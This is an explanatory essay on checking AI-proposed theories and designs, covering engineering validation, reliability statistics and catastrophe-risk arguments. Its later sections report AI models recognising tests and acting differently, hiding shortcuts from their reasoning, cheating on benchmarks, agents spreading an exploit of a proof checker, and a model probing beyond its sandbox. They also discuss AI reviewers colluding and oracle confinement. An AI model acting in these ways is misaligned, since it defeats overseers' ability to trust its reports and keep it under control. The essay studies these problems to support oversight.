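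Checking false alarms also takes time. Zubeldia and colleagues found that under 10 percent of reports were false alarms for most systems, but 30 percent of the mathematical errors that leading systems reported in the unaltered astrophysics papers were not errors. A theorist would most need to trust reports of mathematical errors. The researchers did not test whether AI reviewers can judge novelty or importance, and planted errors are by design confined to a specific place in the text. Hsu's paper had a different kind of problem, because its condition was sound but did not apply to the question it was meant to settle.

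A review that finds an error in a theorem is therefore more useful if it includes a counterexample. A physicist may need days to find out whether to believe an AI system that says only that the theorem is wrong. The physicist can often check a counterexample, like the one Tooby-Smith gave for the two Higgs fields, in minutes.

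## How a proposed design can be checked

A broken prototype shows that a design is flawed, but a prototype that survives a test may still fail on the next flight or in a hotter summer. Engineers therefore check a design in stages, starting with the cheapest, and keep checking it after people have begun to use it.

### From simulation to service

JetZero, an American start-up, is developing an airliner whose wings and body form a single shape. For a demonstration, its partners programmed AI agents with the design rules of Norm Princen, formerly Boeing's chief engineer for aircraft of this kind. The agents could alter dozens of configurations and analyse their aerodynamics overnight. The company's head says it is now running a million conceptual designs, according to JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026). Most of these designs have to be ruled out by simulation, because the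 company cannot build them all.

Suppose the chosen design includes a bracket that holds a wing flap, and an AI system has made it a third lighter than usual by shaping it like a tree root. Engineers would first simulate the bracket again, preferably with different software and with loads they had calculated themselves. A search for high scores can produce a design that relies on errors in the simulator, much as Thompson's circuit relied on the quirks of one chip, and a second program is less likely to have the same errors.

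The engineers would then test the parts. They would pull samples of the metal until the metal snapped, break several brackets, and mount another bracket in a rig with its bolts and hinge. They would start with small pieces because, if a complete wing failed, they might not be able to tell which of its several thousand parts was the cause. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, so the engineers would eventually load a whole wing to that point. Test pilots would fly a prototype, slowly at first.

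Tests cover only some conditions, so an approved design comes with operating limits, such as a maximum speed and a number of flights after which mechanics must replace the bracket. Airlines also inspect the bracket and report any cracks to the manufacturer. If cracks appear sooner than predicted, the regulator can shorten the time between inspections or ground the fleet.

### How engineers check the simulator

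Makers of commercial aircraft can make up for a doubtful simulation with hours of flight testing. NASA (2026) explains in a handbook that its engineers often can't, because they build one-of-a-kind spacecraft with few chances to fly. They therefore depend on simulators more than most engineers do, and NASA has written rules for checking those simulators.

The rules go back to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage to the heat-resistant tiles with a program called Crater, although the foam had several hundred times the volume of any debris in the program's test data. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage. The shuttle broke up on its return,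 killing all seven astronauts.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) and its handbook separate verification from validation. To verify a simulator, engineers check that it solves its equations correctly. For example, they might have it calculate how far a diving board bends, a problem with an exact answer. The program divides the board into small pieces, and in a common method, halving the size of the pieces should cut the error to a quarter. Errors that fall from 8 to 2 to 0.5 percent would be reassuring, while errors that fall from 8 to 5 to 4 percent would suggest a programming mistake.

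To validate the simulator, engineers compare its results with measurements of the real system or a similar one. The handbook advises them to finish verification first. Otherwise they might blame the model's physics for a mismatch caused by a bug, or trust a match that occurred only because two errors cancelled. The NASA standard grades the evidence from 0 to 4. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the top grade for validation requires all the simulator's results to agree well with data from the real system across its full range of operation.

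NASA also tells developers to record the limits within which people may use a simulator, and analysts to report any result obtained outside them. This is especially useful when an AI system does the designing, because the best-scoring shapes may be unlike anything in the validation tests. The simulator could flag such shapes so that nobody accepts them on their scores alone. Engineers could then build and measure a few of them and use the results to extend the simulator's range.

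### 299 tests without a failure

Suppose the engineers test *n* brackets and none breaks. If a fraction *R* of all such brackets would survive the test, the chance that all *n* survive is *Rⁿ*. To claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, they need enough tests that a worse design would pass them all with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*. Setting *Rⁿ* equal to 1 − *C* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

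To show with 95 percent confidence that a bracket design is 99 percent reliable, engineers need 299 tests without a failure, because ln(0.05) divided by ln(0.99) is just over 298. For 99.9 percent reliability, they need about 3,000. If one bracket breaks, they need 473 tests in total to claim 99 percent reliability at the same confidence. A factory can afford to test that many brackets, but manufacturers don't build 299 wings for destructive testing.

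The confidence figure applies to one design tested once. If an AI system can redesign the bracket overnight, the engineers may be tempted to submit new versions until one passes. If twenty versions are each exactly 99 percent reliable, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes all 299 tests. The engineers should therefore record the versions that failed.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The first jet airliner, the Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952, and by the end of 1953 a section of its cabin had survived about 18,000 simulated flights. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, after about 1,300 and 900 flights. Engineers had earlier tested the same cabin section at twice the normal pressure. This stretched the metal at the corners of the openings, where cracks start, and made it last much longer than the metal in the aircraft in passenger service.

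### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures happen at a steady rate λ, the chance of flying *t* hours without one is *e*^(−λ*t*). Showing through flight testing, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion per hour takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. The world's jet airliners together fly roughly 70 million hours a year, so they would need more than 40 years.

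In the early 1990s, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could never establish very low failure rates for software. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

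One possible shortcut is to remove bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on any given input fell from 98 percent after programmers had removed one bug to 0.08 percent after six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

The other idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the answer most versions give. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the chance of failure could be as high as one in a hundred every hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent,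 using 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed on the same input far more often than independent versions would have.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that seldom respond. With very fast tests, a system that receives one input a day could in theory be shown to meet the target after 16 months of testing, compared with more than a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

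Airliners fly safely anyway, because engineers have other kinds of evidence. They understand many of the ways parts fail. For example, they know how fast cracks grow in aluminium, so they can schedule inspections to find a crack while it is still short.

Engineers also build in redundancy. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, provided nothing can disable both at once. That condition can be hard to meet. In 1989, fragments from an exploding engine fan disabled all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 over Iowa.

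Finally, a new airliner usually resembles earlier ones closely enough that their decades of service are evidence of its safety. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore inferred from tests and other evidence rather than measured directly.

### When the design is unfamiliar

An unfamiliar AI design weakens all three kinds of evidence. Engineers can't list the ways a part might fail if they don't know why it works, as with the radio chips that their own designers could not explain. Redundancy helps less if the same AI model designed both the main system and the backup, because it may have made the same mistake in both. And a shape that nobody has built before has no service record.

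Engineers can regain some of this support by changing what they ask for. They could accept a bracket that is only a quarter lighter, provided its shape is simple enough for them to calculate the stresses by hand. They could also ask for separate modules. A control unit with ten on-off switches has 1,024 combinations, and if the switches all affect one another, engineers may have to test every one. If each switch affects only its own module, they need just twenty tests, one for each setting of each switch.

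Another approach is to limit what the design can do. Many domestic boilers have a valve that opens at three bars of pressure, whatever the electronics do. If an AI system designed an elaborate controller for such a boiler, engineers would only have to verify that the valve works to rule out an explosion from excess pressure. For some designs, a formal proof can establish the limit, for instance that a controller never opens a fuel valve beyond a certain point if its sensors are accurate to 2 percent. Engineers would still have to test whether the sensors are that accurate.

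Engineers could also ask the AI system to predict how the design will fail. If it predicted where and at what load a bracket would break, and ten brackets then broke there within a few percent of that load, that would be good evidence that the calculation included the right physics. It would be much stronger evidence than ten brackets merely passing a test. All these measures guard against honest mistakes. Engineers would need other precautions against an AI system that hid a flaw on purpose.

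### What regulators have published

Aviation regulators have written more about AI on board aircraft than about AI used to design them. In the United States, anyone seeking approval for a new aircraft must show that it meets the safety rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the design itself, as its *N 8110.120* sets out. A bracket must therefore meet the same strength requirements whether a person or an AI system designed it.

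JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, a consultancy, says no FAA rule or advisory circular covers AI-based aircraft design. It expects the agency to treat an AI system's results as inputs that engineers must verify independently. This is plausible, but JDA's author used AI to summarize the FAA's policies, so the details are only a guess. In June 2026 the FAA proposed updating its standards for large aircraft so that new designs would need fewer exemptions and special conditions. For AI in general, the agency favours small steps in its published roadmap. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the agency as saying that people can gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft, which need less assurance than scheduled passenger flights.

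Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), comes closest to a rule for AI design tools. It said in a conference paper that an AI tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that the tool is dependable, if people have "fully and independently verified" its outputs. If they rely on an output without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This approach is sensible for a bracket, which engineers can test until it breaks. It is harder to apply to 100,000 lines of engine-control code, because a full check might take as much work as writing the code.

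In 2024 guidance on AI on board aircraft, EASA said it would not at first accept AI in the most safety-critical components. The guidance also recommends monitoring the AI's output, keeping a conventional backup ready to take over, and collecting data in service. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to systems that operate with no person present.

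Engineering standards bodies are also working on this question. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a group that studies Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a joint European and American standard for AI in aviation, planned for the end of 2026. It also lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix may matter most for AI used in design, because it covers tools as well as products.

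### When the test could be the disaster

Stage-by-stage testing works only if people can tolerate a failure at each stage. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because one form of lithium in the fuel, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, contributed a great deal. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

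Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to show that experts can get a model wrong even when they know the stakes are high. Their main argument concerns reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure is correct only if the report's reasoning is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

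$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, so nearly all the danger comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

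Particle colliders are a test case for checking safety arguments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people worried that it could create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. One reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there. An influential analysis based on this argument put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance that at least one step is wrong.

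In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here if it had not survived. They corrected the argument and found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

People feared that the larger collider near Geneva might make dangerous black holes, and Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three separate arguments that it would not. First, any black hole it made should evaporate at once. Second, if such black holes did not evaporate and were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have harmed the Earth, unless black holes quickly lose their electric charge, and known physics suggests that they could not. Third, if black holes could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed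 dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers the case where the one before it fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put the risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Human reasoning is never that reliable, so the figure can only be an estimate of the risk if the physics is right.

Ord and colleagues' argument is weakest in its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. They use one in a thousand as an illustration and admit that nobody knows the right value. A flaw in a proof of safety doesn't make the collider dangerous, and when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the flaw they found, the estimated risk went down. Ord and colleagues' formula is a good reason to distrust a tiny reported probability, but it can't supply the correct one.

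Some people object that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that if there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that worries about tiny probabilities don't apply when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The pencil reply doesn't cover experiments that create conditions never seen on Earth, because people can name a mechanism by which those might destroy the world.

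An AI system asked for a new source of energy might propose such an experiment and argue that it is safe. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, having one team look for dangers another has missed, and finding several independent arguments. AI systems could do much of this work cheaply. But safety arguments from the same model may share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, so at least one should come from elsewhere and rely on observations, such as the survival of dense stars, instead of on the proposed theory.

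## Whether to trust a proposal people cannot follow

Checking a theory or a design requires somebody who knows what to look for. An AI system might propose a factory that builds objects from individual molecules, and support it with ten thousand pages that no engineer could follow to the end. People would then have to decide whether to trust the proposal on some other basis, such as the system's past successes or another AI system's opinion.

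### Is checking easier than inventing?

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 2,021 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer, 43 × 47, takes one multiplication. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings, thinks most research is like this. His reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), argues that checking is much easier than inventing in practically every field. Many physicists can see that general relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit, though they could not have come up with it. Someone who could never build a quantum computer can still run a calculation on one and see whether the answer is right.

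John Wentworth, another safety researcher, disagrees in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks checking looks easy because people have mostly considered problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. A reader gave a similar example with primes. Someone asked for a product of exactly two primes can pick two and multiply them, but a checker who sees only the product has to factor it.

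One commenter replied that the checker can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop. Wentworth thought this would not work against an inventor who wants to fool the checker. The commenter agreed that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the checker has to look everywhere, but said a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. In one contest, programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and laypeople can see the trick fairly quickly when someone shows it to them. Another reader objected that pointing out flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left. The two sides are partly discussing different claims, since a single example can show that a program has a flaw, but showing that it has none means covering every input it could receive.

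Flaws can also go unnoticed for years when nobody is trying to hide them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

Wentworth's better argument is that in many fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, which itself takes expertise. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he compares delegated work to household goods, which are often bad in ways that buyers don't notice. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows indoor air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer who stands in front of the machine feels cold air and leaves a good review. Christiano disputed how much the flaw matters, but most buyers would not know about it.

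Yudkowsky also uses the example of an air conditioner in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. (MIRI is the research institute he co-founded.) He argues that people in the thirteenth century would not see why the air comes out cold even if they studied the complete design, because it uses laws of physics they didn't know. He expects people to have the same trouble with a much more capable AI system's plans. The system would consider options they would never think of, and it could choose its answers to deceive them. He concludes that no AI output could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it.

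### A theory, a bridge and a molecular machine

Physical theories fit Christiano's view best. A theory is usually short and often makes numerical predictions, and a wrong one hurts nobody until someone builds something that depends on it. Wentworth's point still matters, because a checker can follow every step and miss that the theory answers a different question, as the referees of Steve Hsu's paper did.

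Bridges are nearly as easy to check, because engineers know most of the ways they fail and can load them with lorries before they open. But engineers learned some of those ways late. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of a much stronger wind, but a wind of under 70 kilometres an hour set the thin deck twisting, and the twisting grew until the deck broke up. Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels, which is simple once they know the test is needed. If an AI system proposed an unfamiliar kind of bridge, they might again overlook a necessary check, though the harm would probably be limited to the bridge and the people on it.

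A molecular machine is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs one that breaks down plastic in the sea. Chemists could quickly confirm that it breaks down plastic, but people would also want to know that it does nothing harmful in any creature or any water for as long as it lasts. No list of tests could completely rule out such harm.

Such a list can leave out important effects, as the history of refrigerants shows. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerant and blew out a candle with it to show, correctly, that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that gases of this family, the CFCs, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. With electricity, Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century people could have switched on an air conditioner and felt the cold air, but they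 could not have known about the damage to the ozone.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for machines that spread through the environment, especially if they could copy themselves. He is mainly concerned with an act large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His argument matters less when people can try the design safely. For example, a household that can't follow the design of a router antenna risks very little by trying it.

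### What a good record covers

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, but people could check those answers, and developers find it easiest to train AI on tasks whose answers can be checked. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and hardly any time to check. A program can reward a model for each correct solution, so the model can practise on as many puzzles as its developers like.

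As with tests of brackets, a long run of correct answers shows only that the error rate is low on questions of the same kind. It doesn't show that the error rate is low for proposals nobody can follow, because they are different from those questions.

The record is also weaker evidence if the system can tell when people are testing it. A system that recognises every test and behaves honestly only then would pass as many tests as an honest one. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that such a model could appear harmless during evaluation and act differently once people are using it.

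Current models recognise many tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.6, which identified evaluations correctly 80 percent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72 percent and mentioned it in 11 percent. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. This is evidence that the awareness itself affects what models do. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this awareness is much higher in Google's October 2026 model and that the evidence on how much it matters is mixed.

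Testing is still useful when a system fails to recognise some of the tests. Suppose a dishonest system cheats on one in ten of the tasks it takes for real work, and people notice whenever it cheats. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, each test has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, and its chance of getting through a hundred tests is 13 percent. If it recognises 99 percent, its chance of getting through rises to about 90 percent.

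### Shortcuts that the model does not mention

Language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people could read it for signs of cheating. Google examined what happens when training discourages a model from writing about shortcuts, using a model from a small training run that was not part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the company's safety report. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while mentions of them in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that it took silently rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

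In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than to stop taking them.

The newest models take fewer shortcuts. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security start-up, with 25 scenarios in which a model can cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1 percent, while models from several other companies cheated at least 10 percent of the time. Gray Swan points out that agents get chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If a design project offered a hundred such chances, and the model's choices were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat at least once in about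 55 percent of projects.

### Explanations that convince

People could also ask the system to explain its proposal until they were satisfied, but their satisfaction would not show that the proposal was right, because AI systems are very good at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

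A physicist asked to accept a theory, unlike someone asked to give money, can check the argument by redoing the algebra. When the algebra is too long or too unfamiliar to redo, the physicist has to rely on how convincing the explanation sounds. If a system can convince people of a correct explanation 95 percent of the time and of a wrong one 80 percent of the time, their being convinced provides only about a quarter of a bit of evidence that the explanation is correct. A single precise prediction that a measurement confirms can provide more than six bits.

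A model's stated reasons may not explain its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that an Anthropic model often gave invalid justifications for harmful actions during security tests. The model also frequently took such actions in situations where it said, when asked directly, that they would harm real people.

### Relying on experts, and understanding

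People often believe experts whose reasoning they can't follow. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig used the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He argued that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it, if there are good reasons to think somebody else has it. In a later article he added that the expert must be truthful, competent and conscientious, and must know the limits of their knowledge.

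There is plenty of evidence that AI systems are competent, but their undisclosed shortcuts are a reason to doubt that they are truthful and conscientious. Hardwig's physicists also had reputations to lose, and rival groups might have exposed a mistake. Copies of one AI model can check each other's arithmetic, but they share a training history, so they provide much less independent support than 99 physicists.

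In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, whose programs design optical experiments, and his colleagues considered how AI could help people understand science. They adopted a philosophical account in which scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A cook who understands something about heat, for example, knows that soup cools faster in a wide, shallow pan than in a tall pot. An AI system can help by showing people things they could not otherwise observe, or by suggesting ideas for them to work out themselves. It might also come to understand a theory itself.

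For that last possibility, Krenn and his colleagues proposed a test in which a person or an AI system teaches a theory to a student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee finds the student's explanations as good as the teacher's, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. This is a good test of teaching, but the theory could still be wrong. For well over a thousand years, astronomers taught Ptolemy's mistaken system, in which the planets move around the Earth.

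Some people would accept a theory they could not understand if its predictions were accurate enough. Shalyt and colleagues want AI to produce explicit theories, but they also present the case for this view. Some AI discoveries might depend on new mathematics that AI systems could communicate to one another but not to people, so waiting for people to understand might only slow progress. They also point out that Euclid and Ptolemy described light well enough to make useful predictions, although they were wrong about how vision works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works.

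Doctors could use aspirin without knowing how it worked because they could see whether patients improved. Opaque weather forecasts are acceptable because people find out within days whether they were right. An opaque theory of quantum gravity would have no such record, and the first sign of a flaw in an opaque reactor design might be an accident. Shalyt and colleagues cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who complained that a theory linking only inputs and outputs lacks "conceptual handles" for anyone to question. This makes it hard to tell where such a theory will stop working, whereas physicists can estimate the energy at which an effective field theory may fail.

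### Asking another AI system

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people will struggle to evaluate a large program written by a language model, but that another model could point out possible bugs. People could then check whether each bug is real, which is much easier than finding it. The same could work for a design, provided the reviewing models notice the flaws and report them.

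Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems with instructions not to cheat. They solved 37 in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs, and word of it spread through a shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents quickly submitted apparent solutions to the remaining problems. Nine percent of the agents exploited the flaw deliberately, and another 5 percent did so after seeing others get ahead. About 24 percent refused, and some of them reported the cheating. The other 62 percent never noticed the flaw.

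Some agents reported copies of themselves, which is encouraging. But an engineer who had picked one agent at random as a reviewer would have had only about a one-in-four chance of getting one that had noticed the flaw and refused to use it. Dedicated reviewers would probably do better, since these agents were busy solving problems.

Yudkowsky expects reviewers to fail for a different reason. He argues that a system designing a molecular machine could promise the reviewing system a share of whatever it gained, and that sufficiently intelligent systems could verify each other's promises. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler replies that people can readily prevent such collusion by using systems with different designs, training and goals, and by keeping them from remembering earlier exchanges. This is persuasive if the systems really differ, but companies train their models on much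 of the same text, so current systems may be more alike than Drexler's argument allows.

### Systems that only answer questions

Another remedy is to let the AI act on the world only by answering questions, which would suit requests for theories and designs well. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this kind of AI, called an "oracle", in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They considered ways to control one, such as isolating it physically and restricting its answers, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

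An oracle that cannot build anything itself could still cause a dangerous machine to be built if people act on its answers. Short answers leave less room for manipulation, since a yes or no carries just one bit, while a ten-thousand-page design contains more than 200 million. But few people who want a factory design would be satisfied with a yes or no.

Drexler proposes replacing a single general system with many services that each do a limited task. One service might generate bridge designs, another might estimate their cost and a third might look for ways they could fail. Each could be better than any person at its task without having long-term plans of its own. Drexler also argues that developers can optimise advice for quality without optimising it to make people accept it. That would reduce the problem of persuasion, but the common method of training on people's ratings rewards answers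 that people like.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* calls this kind of arrangement unstable because somebody will turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and sending the answers to the robot. Many people already use AI systems as agents, as in the rubidium experiment at Yale.

Agents can also be hard to confine. UK AISI describes a cyber-security test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and at one point wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

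### Explanations people can test

People could also insist on explanations that make predictions. Rana Adhikari's group took months to work out the purpose of the extra ring in one computer-designed gravitational wave detector. If the design had come with an explanation, they could have tested that explanation by removing the ring from the simulation and seeing how much the quantum noise increased. Engineers could ask an AI system to explain the purpose of every part of a design and predict how much worse the design would perform without it. For a theory, physicists could ask for a list of novel predictions and the assumption each one depends on.

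This method works best when each part has its own job. It would be hard to apply to a radio chip whose behaviour depends on hundreds of metal tiles at once, or to Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, with its unconnected cells. A dishonest system could also explain every part accurately except for one harmful feature. Engineers could reject any design with features they can't account for, but they would lose some good designs.

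### A correct design that nobody should build

In 2021 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, changed a program for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that in less than six hours the program generated 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them. Confirming that the molecules were as poisonous as predicted would have shown that the program worked, but it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to make them.

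Verification and validation show only whether a design does its job, so people have to decide separately whether they want that job done. This can be difficult even when the purpose is peaceful. An inexpensive way to enrich uranium, for example, would help power stations but also make bombs easier to build. Publishing the method would let many engineers look for mistakes, but anyone could use it. Keeping it secret to prevent misuse would leave only a few people to check it, and they might miss a dangerous mistake.
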